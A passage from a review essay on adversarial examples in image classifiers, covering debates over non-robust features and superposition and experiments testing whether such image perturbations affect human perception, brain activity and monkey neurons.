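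The original team accepted both results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They replied that they had never meant to deny that some adversarial examples come from bugs, only to claim that some come from useful patterns, so removing the bugs would not remove the problem. They added that their account of transfer predicts examples like Nakkiran's, which do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing. That seems right, and it suggests that the attacks on commercial models, which have to transfer, exploit more than the quirks of a single network.

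### What the retrained network learned

Another objection was that the wrong labels could themselves carry information. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network only on unaltered pictures that another model had mislabelled, and it still did well on the correctly labelled test set. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on that mistake learns to associate green with "frog", so it labels some real frogs correctly.

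They regard this as the same effect as in their own experiment, since the second network can only benefit if the first one's patterns are useful. But learning from another network's errors doesn't show that the patterns are unfamiliar to people, since anyone can see a green background. The evidence for that has to come from the small size of the changes, and even a small change can slightly alter a familiar pattern.

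In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much such familiar patterns contribute. When the new labels are random, visible patterns start out unrelated to them, so even a slight push towards the new class gives a network something to learn. With a fixed rule, visible patterns are strongly associated with the wrong label, and a small change can't reverse that association. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, it scored 23.5% after training on the random-label set, well above guessing, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule set. The 43.7% from the fixed-rule set is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3% from the random-label set.

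In a second reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) found a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, though neither component is both. An attack on this mixture would reverse only the useless part. A network trained on the fixed-rule set would then learn to link the useful part to the wrong label and would fail on ordinary pictures. The actual networks did not fail, so the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition can express. Goh's other construction fits the result better. It combines many fragile patterns, each nearly useless alone, into one that predicts the label well.

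Nakkiran noticed a further consequence of the fixed-rule experiment. If the classes are renamed so that every altered picture carries the label a person would give it, the training set looks entirely normal, with cats labelled "cat". But a network trained on it would call ordinary cats "birds", and would make the corresponding mistake on 43.7% of all test pictures. A person who learned from the same pictures and labels would presumably learn what a cat is, though the experiment did not test people. If so, the two learners extend the same evidence differently, as the extension claim says. However, building the misleading training set required a network, and a person might not be able to see the changes at all, in which case the difference would be in what the two learners can see.

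### Features that share directions

A network could also be vulnerable because of how it stores its features, even if the features are familiar. Each layer of a network represents a picture as a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and researchers often treat a feature as a direction in that space. The network can store up to n features at right angles to one another and read each one without interference from the rest. To store more than n, it has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. This usually does little harm, because few features are present in any one picture.

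With two numbers, for instance, a network can store three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. Turning one feature up by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. In a larger network, suppose that 100 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. An attacker who nudges each of them by 0.05 in the right direction raises the reading for "dog" by

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5,

ten times as much as by nudging "dog" itself by 0.05. The effects add up as they do in a linear classifier. On this account a network might recognise cats by their ears and tails, as people do, and still misread an unnatural combination of faint features. An adversarial error would then be poor evidence for the feature claim.

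Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. When features occurred more rarely in the data, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became more vulnerable. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. In the networks they compared, the average overlap between features was about half as large with adversarial training as without it.

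Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker, because nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to separate a layer's activity into features, and found that it reconstructed activity more accurately in more robust networks. They infer that these networks have less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation. But a robust network may have discarded much of the fine detail, which could also make its activity easier to reconstruct. They also found that PGD examples activated about 351 features in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for ordinary pictures. Interference would produce this increase, but it could have other causes.

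Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could calculate the true class after any change. Each input contained some evidence for each of several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. They forced a small linear network to pass this information through fewer numbers than there were classes. For such a network, the most effective change follows directly from the overlaps:

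δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_new − w_old),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_new and w_old are the directions along which the network reads the wrong and the right class. The changes found by PGD pointed almost exactly this way, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored 0. When the network had as many numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at all.

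The toy task also gives an alternative explanation of transfer. Separately trained networks arranged their features differently when the evidence for different classes was unrelated, and attacks transferred between them 5% of the time. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and the transfer rate was then 98%. Networks might share a weakness because they arrange similar features in similar ways, even if the adversarial change to the input contains no pattern typical of the wrong class.

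It is less clear how much superposition explains in ordinary networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the answer, and checked how well the overlaps between classes predicted each attack's side effects on the other eight classes. With two numbers in that layer, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten numbers, one for each class, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded, so something else must account for most of their structure, possibly overlaps in earlier layers, which this test didn't measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and present it as complementing the other explanations. Gorton and Lewis suggest it may be the primary cause, but the evidence from real networks doesn't support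 a claim that strong.

The superposition explanation must also account for the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis propose that adversarial changes contain interfering combinations of useful features, and that a new network can learn from these. They did not repeat the experiment on networks with more and less superposition to test this.

### How many images a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. If this set is large enough to reach almost everywhere in the space of possible images, some part of it will lie close to any image, and an attacker will need only a small change to make the network assign that image to the class.

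To sample the set for "cat", they started from random static and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that it was looking at a cat. They repeated this from many starting points and measured how the resulting images varied. Their main measure was the participation ratio,

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²),

where D is the number of colour values in a picture and each λ is the variance of the images along one of D perpendicular directions (the principal components). With three directions and variances of 2, 2 and 2, the ratio is 36/12 = 3. With variances of 4, 1 and 1 it is 36/18 = 2, and with 6, 0 and 0 it is 1. It therefore counts the directions in which a set varies, giving little weight to those in which it varies little.

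A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of images spans, was about 3,060 for the images an ordinary network assigned to a class and about 10 for the real photographs in a class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring images, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the figures were over 130,000 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

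The result was similar for CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Its sets had a participation ratio above 135,000 for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a string of random letters. The high figure is therefore weak evidence about how CLIP represents bedrooms in particular.

In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d, its expected squared distance from a random image is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. D is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. At that size, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional set to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the usual budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean length of at most 1.7. The model predicts that higher-dimensional sets are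 closer, but it does not show that they are close enough for an attack.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested the predictions that more robust networks have sets of lower dimension and that those sets lie further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, and the squared distance rose from near zero to about 600. In a few classes with especially low ratios, some samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, whereas nearly all the others looked like static. These results are correlations, so adversarial training may lower the dimension and raise the robustness without either causing the other.

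The comparison with people is weaker, because the figure of about 10 describes only natural photographs. Salvatore and colleagues did not measure the full set of images that people would accept as a cat, which also includes drawings, cartoons, and photographs in false colours or covered in static. In one strict sense that set has all 3,072 dimensions, since a person who recognises a cat will still recognise it after a tiny change in any direction. Tiny changes would add little to the participation ratio, but the more drastic variations might add a lot, and nobody knows how much. The sampling also differed, because the network's images started from static, which already varies in every direction, while the photographs came from cameras.

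So the contrast between 3,060 and 10 does not measure the difference between networks and people, and robustness may not require a ratio anywhere near 10. The correlation among the 18 networks is unaffected, because it involves no human comparison. These networks also confidently label static as a cat, which is clear without measuring any dimension. The fooling images revealed the same kind of error, and the same caveat applies here, because the networks had no "none of these" label to choose.

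### Artefacts

Buckner accepts that many of the fragile patterns help to predict the label and are more than overfitting. But he argues that some of them may be artefacts, regular traces that an instrument produces when it interacts with the world. For example, lens flare puts bright rings in a photograph whenever the camera points towards the sun, though there were no rings in the scene. A viewer might mistake the rings for objects, but someone who understands lens flare can use them to work out where the sun was. Similarly, the Doppler effect can mislead a listener into thinking that a passing train's horn itself drops in pitch, but weather radar uses the same kind of shift to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

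The many layers of processing in a network could produce similar artefacts. An artefact that appears more often with cats than with dogs would improve the network's accuracy, and a new network could learn it from relabelled pictures. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues therefore can't distinguish an artefact from a real pattern in photographs of cats, since both predict the label. The feature claim would be true in either case, because the network would be using something that people don't. But the network could behave differently on new data depending on which it had learned. A real pattern might be as good a basis for recognising cats as the ones people use, just as some birds can tell feathers apart by colours that people can't see. An artefact might stop predicting the label when the camera or the kind of picture changes, unless someone understands its origin well enough to correct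 for it.

One way to tell them apart is to train many different kinds of network on the same data and look for patterns that appear in every network. The faint patterns carried over to five other designs, which is evidence that they are not artefacts of a single design. But those networks learned from the same photographs by much the same method, so the patterns could still come from the method or from the way the photographs were recorded.

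Buckner suggests that people may miss these patterns because human eyesight is less acute, or because they can't take in patterns spread across a whole image. Some of what looks like noise may also contain features that people can recognise. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged the changes that fooled 270 networks on the same picture. People shown only the average identified the original object 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing.

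## Showing adversarial images to people

Nguyen and colleagues described some of their fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this claim and others like it on 1,800 people online in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told most participants that a machine had labelled some pictures and sometimes gave surprising answers, then asked them to guess the machine's label for each picture.

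In the first of eight experiments, each person saw 48 fooling images that AlexNet had confidently labelled. Each image came with two labels, AlexNet's and one taken at random from the other 47 images. People chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and chose it more often than the alternative for 45 of the 48 images.

A person could do this with very little information, for example by preferring "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob because bagels are roughly that colour. Zhou and Firestone saw this problem, so in a second experiment they replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement fell but stayed above chance. Two further experiments listed all 48 labels at once, and in one of them people just answered "What is this?" The remaining experiments used different kinds of adversarial image. With the handwritten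 digits, for instance, people had to say which digit they would choose if they couldn't give the original one.

| Pictures | Options | People counted as agreeing | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
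| Fooling images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | 8 images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated the average agreement when they reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* The two measures give very different impressions, especially with 48 labels. Someone guessing at random would match AlexNet on one image out of 48, on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it on two or more, plus half of those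 who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this method would count 45% of people guessing at random as agreeing with AlexNet.

The observed figures of 88% and 90% are far above 45%, so people did see something in the images. But a person could be counted despite disagreeing with AlexNet on 46 of 48 images, and none of the 335 people in these two experiments agreed with it on as many as half the images.

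### How a forced choice produces agreement

In a forced choice, people have to pick one of the options even if none of them seems right. They can therefore score well by ruling options out, without recognising anything. Suppose that an image contains an orange curve, and that 8 of the 48 labels, including the machine's, name something orange and curved. A person who notices only the curve, and guesses among the labels that fit it, will agree with the machine at these rates:

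- With one random alternative, 40/47 + ½ × 7/47, or about 93% of the time. The alternative fails to fit in 40 cases out of 47, and in the other 7 the person has to guess.
- With all 48 labels, 1/8 or 12.5% of the time, which is six times the chance rate.
- With four labels that all fit, 1/4 or 25% of the time, which is exactly the chance rate.

The person has seen the same thing in all three cases, and only the options have changed.

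Dujmović and colleagues tested this by choosing harder options. One fooling image that AlexNet labels "volcano" contains a fluorescent orange curve, so they offered "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such images, 100 people agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Another 100 people, given random alternatives for the same images, agreed 49.8% of the time. Cohen's d, here the distance from chance divided by the spread of people's scores, was 0.30 with the harder options and 1.54 with the random ones.

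AlexNet had given these labels more than 99% confidence with all 999 alternatives available. Using its second choice as the alternative was therefore a weak test, because a label AlexNet gave under 1% may not be the alternative people find most plausible. However, a network's confidence isn't directly comparable with a person's. Zhou and Firestone point out that the network's last step exaggerates the lead of the highest-scoring label, and that applying the same calculation to a group of people's votes could also produce high confidence.

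### Which images people saw

The choice of images mattered as much as the choice of options. With 48 labels, people's agreement with AlexNet was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. Much of the agreement came from a few images, such as one labelled "chainlink fence" that resembles a chainlink fence. Dujmović and colleagues showed 100 people five fooling images for each of ten labels and asked which looked most and least like the label. They then showed each set to 100 new people with random alternative labels. Agreement was far above chance for the best images (d = 2.01) and well below it for the worst (d = 0.99 in the other direction), although networks were equally confident about both sets.

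They also looked for kinds of image on which people and networks didn't agree at all. People performed at chance on static that a network had labelled as handwritten digits. They were also shown new static images, made by following the gradients of AlexNet and another network, ResNet-18. They saw three of these at a time and had to say which one contained a given object, and they did no better than chance on any image. People had done better on Zhou and Firestone's static, perhaps because those images often contain a small central "object" when inspected closely.

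Firestone reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' paper for the journal *eLife*, which published the review with their replies. He objected that he and Zhou had set out to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable. He compared this to refuting the claim that a diet is totally ineffective, which is false if 95% of dieters lose some weight, however little. He added that Nguyen had since conceded that the phrase might have been an overstatement. He also thought it unsurprising that if people chose options because they seemed to fit an image, other people would be tempted by them. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Zhou and Firestone had also made stronger claims, including "surprisingly universal agreement" and shared "core visual features".

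Reviewers also raised a problem for this whole kind of research, which is that adversarial images often fail to transfer between networks, yet nobody concludes that those networks see in fundamentally different ways. In response, Dujmović and colleagues added an experiment with 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks had labelled alike. People again agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternative labels were random (d = 1.87), but slightly below chance when the alternatives were harder (d = 0.31). So the images that fooled nearly every network were no better at fooling people.

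Firestone is right about the original claim, since people can connect many of these images with the network's label. But the agreement mostly seems to come from colours, curves and repeated parts, which narrow the options to a handful of labels for a person and to one for a network. That gives some support to the feature claim, though Zhou and Firestone suggest a reason to be cautious about it. People distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog. Neither the networks nor the people who had to choose a label could express that distinction.

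Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, even in a forced choice. They argued that such a failure might reflect the limits of human eyesight or of the screen, and reveal little about how people classify objects. Psychologists would call this a limit on performance rather than competence. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because some attacks visibly change an object's colour or pose.

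### A glimpse of an altered photograph

The panda is the other kind of adversarial image, an ordinary photograph with a small change. The usual assumption is that people notice nothing important about the change. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing people such images very briefly.

Elsayed et al. (2018) made each change with an ensemble of ten networks, since changes that fool many networks are more likely to fool another one. They also put a layer in front of the networks to imitate how the eye blurs whatever is away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 of the 255 steps in an image file, eight times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, so people could see that the picture had been altered. Each of 38 people saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons, for example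 "cat" or "dog".

Any noise makes a glimpsed picture harder to recognise, so more errors on altered photographs would not mean much by themselves. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same change upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped change contains the same values, so it is the same size under any norm and just as noisy. But it no longer lines up with the photograph, so a pattern that had softened the outline of a cat's ear may now fall on the carpet. The flipped changes altered the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. If only the noise affected people, they should have done equally badly with both.

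They made more errors with the upright changes than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same data as its first experiment and gives the difference in error rate as 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval, d = 0.66). Only 22 of the 35 people who classified cats and dogs were less accurate with the upright changes.

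In another condition, neither button was correct. A person might see an aeroplane altered to make networks answer "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of animals or vegetables, people chose the target answer significantly more than half the time. Noise alone should not make people prefer "dog" to "cat" for an aeroplane, so this result is better evidence that the change carries information about its target than the errors people made when one button was correct.

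The flipped control has a weakness, because a change that lines up with the animal may cover the parts people need to recognise it. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright changes and 8.9% with the flipped ones, so they accept that some of the original effect may come from the changes obscuring detail.

Elsayed and colleagues chose short exposures partly to keep people from getting every picture right, and partly to give the brain less time to send signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones. With less of this feedback, the brain should work more like a network that processes a picture in a single pass. They offered two explanations for why people with more time seemed to resist the adversarial changes. Feedback may make people more robust, or people may still be vulnerable to other changes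 that can't be found using single-pass networks. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, locate the differences near the start of visual processing, which suggests that short exposures don't make people and networks alike.

Bartoldson and colleagues contrast their own check with this study, because common attacks fooled their participants without such time pressure. However, their images were tiny, and their best networks were adversarially trained. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that people's answers stay highly stable under small image changes made with standard networks, but not under those made with robust networks.

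### Choosing between two copies of a photograph

If people give the same answer when an image is altered, the changes may have no effect on them, or an effect too small to alter the answer. Veerabadran and colleagues devised a task that can distinguish these possibilities. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat.

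Suppose that a person's judgements vary at random along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A photograph of an omelette lies 2 units on the omelette side of the boundary with "cat", and an adversarial change moves it 0.05 units towards "cat". If the person has to name the object, the error rate rises from 2.3% to 2.6%, which would be very hard to detect. If the person instead compares two copies that differ by 0.05, their shared distance from the boundary cancels out, and the person picks the more cat-like copy 52% of the time instead of 50%.

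A difference of 2 points is still small, and it reaches twice the standard error only after about 2,500 choices. Each of the three main experiments collected about 37,000 choices, spread over budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255. The table describes the experiments using a cat as the example, and its last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices moved from 50% towards the network's.

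| People | One copy | The other copy | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | Cat, changed to be more cat-like | Same cat, changed to be less cat-like | 3 to 5 |
| 396 | Omelette, changed towards "cat" | Same omelette, same change flipped left to right | 5 to 7 |
| 389 | Omelette, changed towards "cat" | Same omelette, changed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 |

The question in the first experiment is a natural one, but one change might simply sharpen the picture while the other blurs it. The second experiment uses a flipped change as the control, this time flipped left to right, because the two sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. The images with unflipped changes still looked more distorted, although a further test indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis.

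The third experiment deals with both problems. People were asked to pick the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others, and their answers changed with the question. Someone who always picked the sharper or less distorted copy would have given the same answer to both questions, agreeing with the network on one and disagreeing on the other, for an average of 50%. It is less clear how people interpreted the question, since neither copy of the omelette image looks like a cat.

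The shift appeared for every target in all three experiments and grew with the size of the change allowed. It was reliable even when no colour value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, with d between 0.18 and 0.20. At that limit, people in the third experiment chose the network's target 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. This comparison is fairer than most because the changes weren't designed to fool either the people or that network, though the network was much more like the ones they were designed to fool.

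The changes therefore bias people and networks in the same direction, but changes that usually determine the network's answer barely affect a person's. When people had to classify a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors even at the largest perturbation size tested. Pictures that had a larger effect on the test network also tended to have a larger effect on people, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

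This weakens one version of the feature claim. The patterns in these changes are visible to people, though many accounts of the altered panda assume otherwise. People differ from networks mostly in how much weight they give the patterns. But Reznik and colleagues point out that a partial overlap can produce an effect on people, so the effect does not show that people and networks draw the line between two categories in the same place. The changes also had to fool several networks at once, which would tend to remove quirks of a single network, like those Nakkiran isolated. People may therefore respond even less to an attack on one network.

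Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons why people respond so weakly. People learn from richer experience than a collection of photographs, use vision for much more than naming objects, represent scenes as separate objects in three dimensions, and have feedback connections in the brain. The first reason is a difference in what people and networks have seen, so it would not support the extension claim.

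All seven people who wrote Elsayed and colleagues' paper also co-wrote this one, and no outside group seems to have repeated the pair-choice experiments. Later work has instead tested whether people can notice such changes. Fazlija (2025) reports that 346 people could detect changes made by six attacks that alter a picture's colours or redraw it with an image generator. Noticing a change is different from being swayed by it, and Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that their more conspicuous changes swayed people more.

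### Edges and shape

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared changes generated using two kinds of network. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Self-attention networks divide the picture into patches and process each one using information from all the others. The two kinds were about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3% and 86.6%. When a picture's shape and texture pointed to different categories, 46.9% of the self-attention networks' decisions matched the shape, compared with 41.7% for the convolutional networks.

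Changes made with convolutional networks and with self-attention networks both moved people's choices in the predicted direction. People agreed with the convolutional networks 51.5% of the time and with the self-attention networks 52.5% of the time, a gap that could easily be chance. The difference was much clearer when 396 people compared two versions of the same photograph, one changed with each kind of network towards the same target. They picked the self-attention version as more like the target at a rate 10 to 13 percentage points above an even split (d = 0.91).

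The changes made using self-attention networks contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph. People tended to prefer the copy whose change had stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16. Veerabadran and colleagues infer that reliance on shape brings a network closer to human perception. That is plausible, but they did not vary reliance on shape on its own, and the two kinds of network differ in many other ways. People may respond more to changes with visible structure, regardless of what the network relies on.

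The result suggests that networks can share some of the visual system's sensitivities without copying its anatomy. Self-attention networks resemble the visual system less than convolutional networks do, and imitating the eye's blur, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important, did not reliably make a large difference in the later experiments.

### Brain responses to adversarial images

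A change might also affect the brain without affecting what a person reports. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. They showed the participants 48 pictures of faces and objects in their original form, with random noise, and with two kinds of adversarial change that made a network answer "gibbon". Participants pressed a button whenever two pictures in a row were both animate or both inanimate. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between versions. It was 97.5% for the originals, 97.7% and 96.6% for the two adversarial versions, and 99.2% for random noise.

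This task was very unlikely to detect a small influence. Half of the pictures showed human or animal faces, and "animate" is still the correct answer for a face that has been pushed towards "gibbon". In the other half, the influence would have shown only if a person mistook an object for an animal.

Han and colleagues compared brains with the network by measuring how differently each responded to every pair of pictures. In several visual areas, the pattern of differences for the adversarial pictures resembled the network's pattern for the originals. They took this as a sign that the visual system registers adversarial changes and later corrects for them. But people's responses to the originals showed no such resemblance, though one would most expect it there. The signals were also weak, so the finding needs to be replicated before it can support firm conclusions.

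Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, scanned the brains of three people, one of them a member of the research team. For each of 40 photographs, they showed the original, an altered version that AlexNet misclassified, and a fooling image that AlexNet gave the same label as the original. Activity in the early visual areas largely followed what people saw. The altered photographs produced responses like the originals, and the fooling images did not. AlexNet's labels followed the opposite pattern, but within the network the fooling images resembled the matching photographs only at the output, not in the intermediate layers.

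AlexNet's intermediate layers gave little sign of its eventual answer, which limits what the scans can show about people. Overall brain activity could be similar for an original image and its altered version even if the alteration had an effect. Such a comparison would probably miss an influence as small as the one in the pair-choice experiments.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted models that predict brain activity from a picture. Models fitted to ordinary photographs also predicted responses to the altered ones, but not to the fooling images. Such models need to be used carefully with adversarial images. McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty (2024), in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models*, found that models of this kind are highly vulnerable to small attacks, so one that predicts the brain's response to ordinary photographs well can still be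 badly wrong about a slightly altered one.

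## Adversarially trained networks compared with human and monkey vision

An attacker can make ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, label a photograph of bananas "African crocodile" without changing any colour value by more than 1% of its range. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) propose the "crocodile conjecture", which is that no change this small can make people see an arbitrary picture as an arbitrary class chosen in advance.

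The word "arbitrary" excludes most known ways to fool human vision. Hard pictures, ambiguous ones such as the duck-rabbit drawing, and visual illusions all depend on a particular image, whereas an attack on a network works on almost any photograph. Wichmann and Geirhos also exclude the experiment with glimpsed photographs by Elsayed and colleagues, because people in it were right only about 75% of the time to begin with and chose between related classes, such as cat and dog. To refute the conjecture, an experimenter would have to show people the altered bananas at the centre of gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and get them to choose "crocodile" over "banana". Wichmann and Geirhos think this is impossible because people recognise objects mainly by shape, and a tiny change can't move an outline very far.

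They accept that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown. An attacker can't compute gradients through a person's visual system, so they have to use a network as a stand-in, and the result depends on how closely that network matches human vision. The smallest changes that Veerabadran and colleagues tested were within the conjecture's limit and shifted people's choices by only about two percentage points, but they were made using ordinary networks. Changes made using a network that more closely resembles human vision might affect people more.

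### Attacking people through a robust network

Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks, which are trained on adversarial examples with the correct labels, as stand-ins for human vision. They compared four versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in this training. One had no adversarial training, and the other three were trained on perturbations limited to a Euclidean size of 1, 3 or 10. For each photograph of an animal, they computed one alteration that would change the network's answer and eight more that would each produce one of the other answers. People saw an altered picture for 200 milliseconds and then had unlimited time to choose among dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

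Changes made with the ordinary network had very little effect on people, even at a budget of 30. At that same budget, changes made with the network trained at a budget of 3 altered about 90% of people's answers. When the changes were targeted at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, up to the same budget, did not have this effect. Disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the result did not depend on hurrying people.

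The attack also worked on photographs from other sources. People chose the target 51% of the time for new kinds of pictures of the same animals and 55% of the time for assorted photographs from the internet. When the starting image was random noise, they chose the target 70% of the time. But noise has no correct answer among the nine animals, so a faint hint of a frog might be enough to make people press "frog".

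To compare people with networks fairly, Gaziv and colleagues also tested the pictures on a separately trained copy of each network. Tiny changes made using an ordinary network fooled its copy but not people. With the robust network this difference nearly disappeared, although it still took a change about twice as large to disrupt people as much as the copy. One would expect the copy to be easier to fool than a person, because it had the same design and training as the attacked network.

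### Whether the changes are small

Spread over the 150,528 colour values of a picture, a change with a Euclidean length of 30 moves a typical value by

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077,

or about 20 of the 255 steps in an image file. The conjecture allows at most 0.01 per value, and therefore a length of at most 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. The table puts these lengths on one scale.

| Change to a picture of 224 by 224 pixels | Euclidean length |
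|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| Largest change the crocodile conjecture covers | 3.9 |
| Change at which people began to choose the target more than 10% of the time | 9 |
| Budget for the 90% and 60% results | 30 |
| Largest change that Elsayed and colleagues allowed | 48.7 |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | 130 |
| Whole picture from black to white | 388 |

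Gaziv and colleagues call 30 small because random changes of that length don't disturb people's recognition, and because it is far below the distance between two photographs. But random noise is a poor standard, as the arithmetic of the fast gradient sign method showed. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, cite earlier work in which a budget above 20 was enough to fool people simply by pasting the target object into the picture, with no model to guide the attack. The distances in the table make this plausible. Squared distance grows in proportion to the area replaced, so a budget of 30 pays for replacing about

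(30 / 130)² ≈ 5%

of a typical photograph, a square roughly 52 pixels wide. A recognisable frog's head fits into that. The blended photographs are therefore a weak control, because they spread the target animal thinly over the whole picture. A small pasted animal would have been a harder one to beat.

The experiment weakens the case for the conjecture but doesn't refute it as Wichmann and Geirhos stated it. Even the weakest reliable effect required more than twice the length the conjecture allows, and the targets were all animals. Image changes made using ordinary networks had suggested that people are stable throughout this range, but changes made using a better stand-in for human vision had large effects. With a still better stand-in, smaller changes might have large effects too.

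People who call the altered dog a cat may not be making a mistake, since a budget of 30 may be large enough to put real cat features into the picture. If it is, the network and the people are both right, and the experiment is evidence that they agree. Either way, the result counts against the feature claim for this network, because the patterns it uses to recognise a cat also look like a cat to people.

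### Neurons in monkey visual cortex

Researchers can test adversarial images on the brain more directly by recording how neurons respond to them. Most of this work is on the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last in a chain of visual areas that monkeys and people use to recognise objects.

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the neurons' activity whether a monkey was looking at a human face or a monkey face, then altered human faces to look like monkey faces. Changes made with 14 ordinary networks had almost no effect on the neurons or on human volunteers, even at the largest size tested. When the researchers used a network fitted to neurons from one of the monkeys, people identified up to 64% of the altered human faces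 as monkeys. The same method had a lower success rate, 19%, on the monkeys' own neurons.

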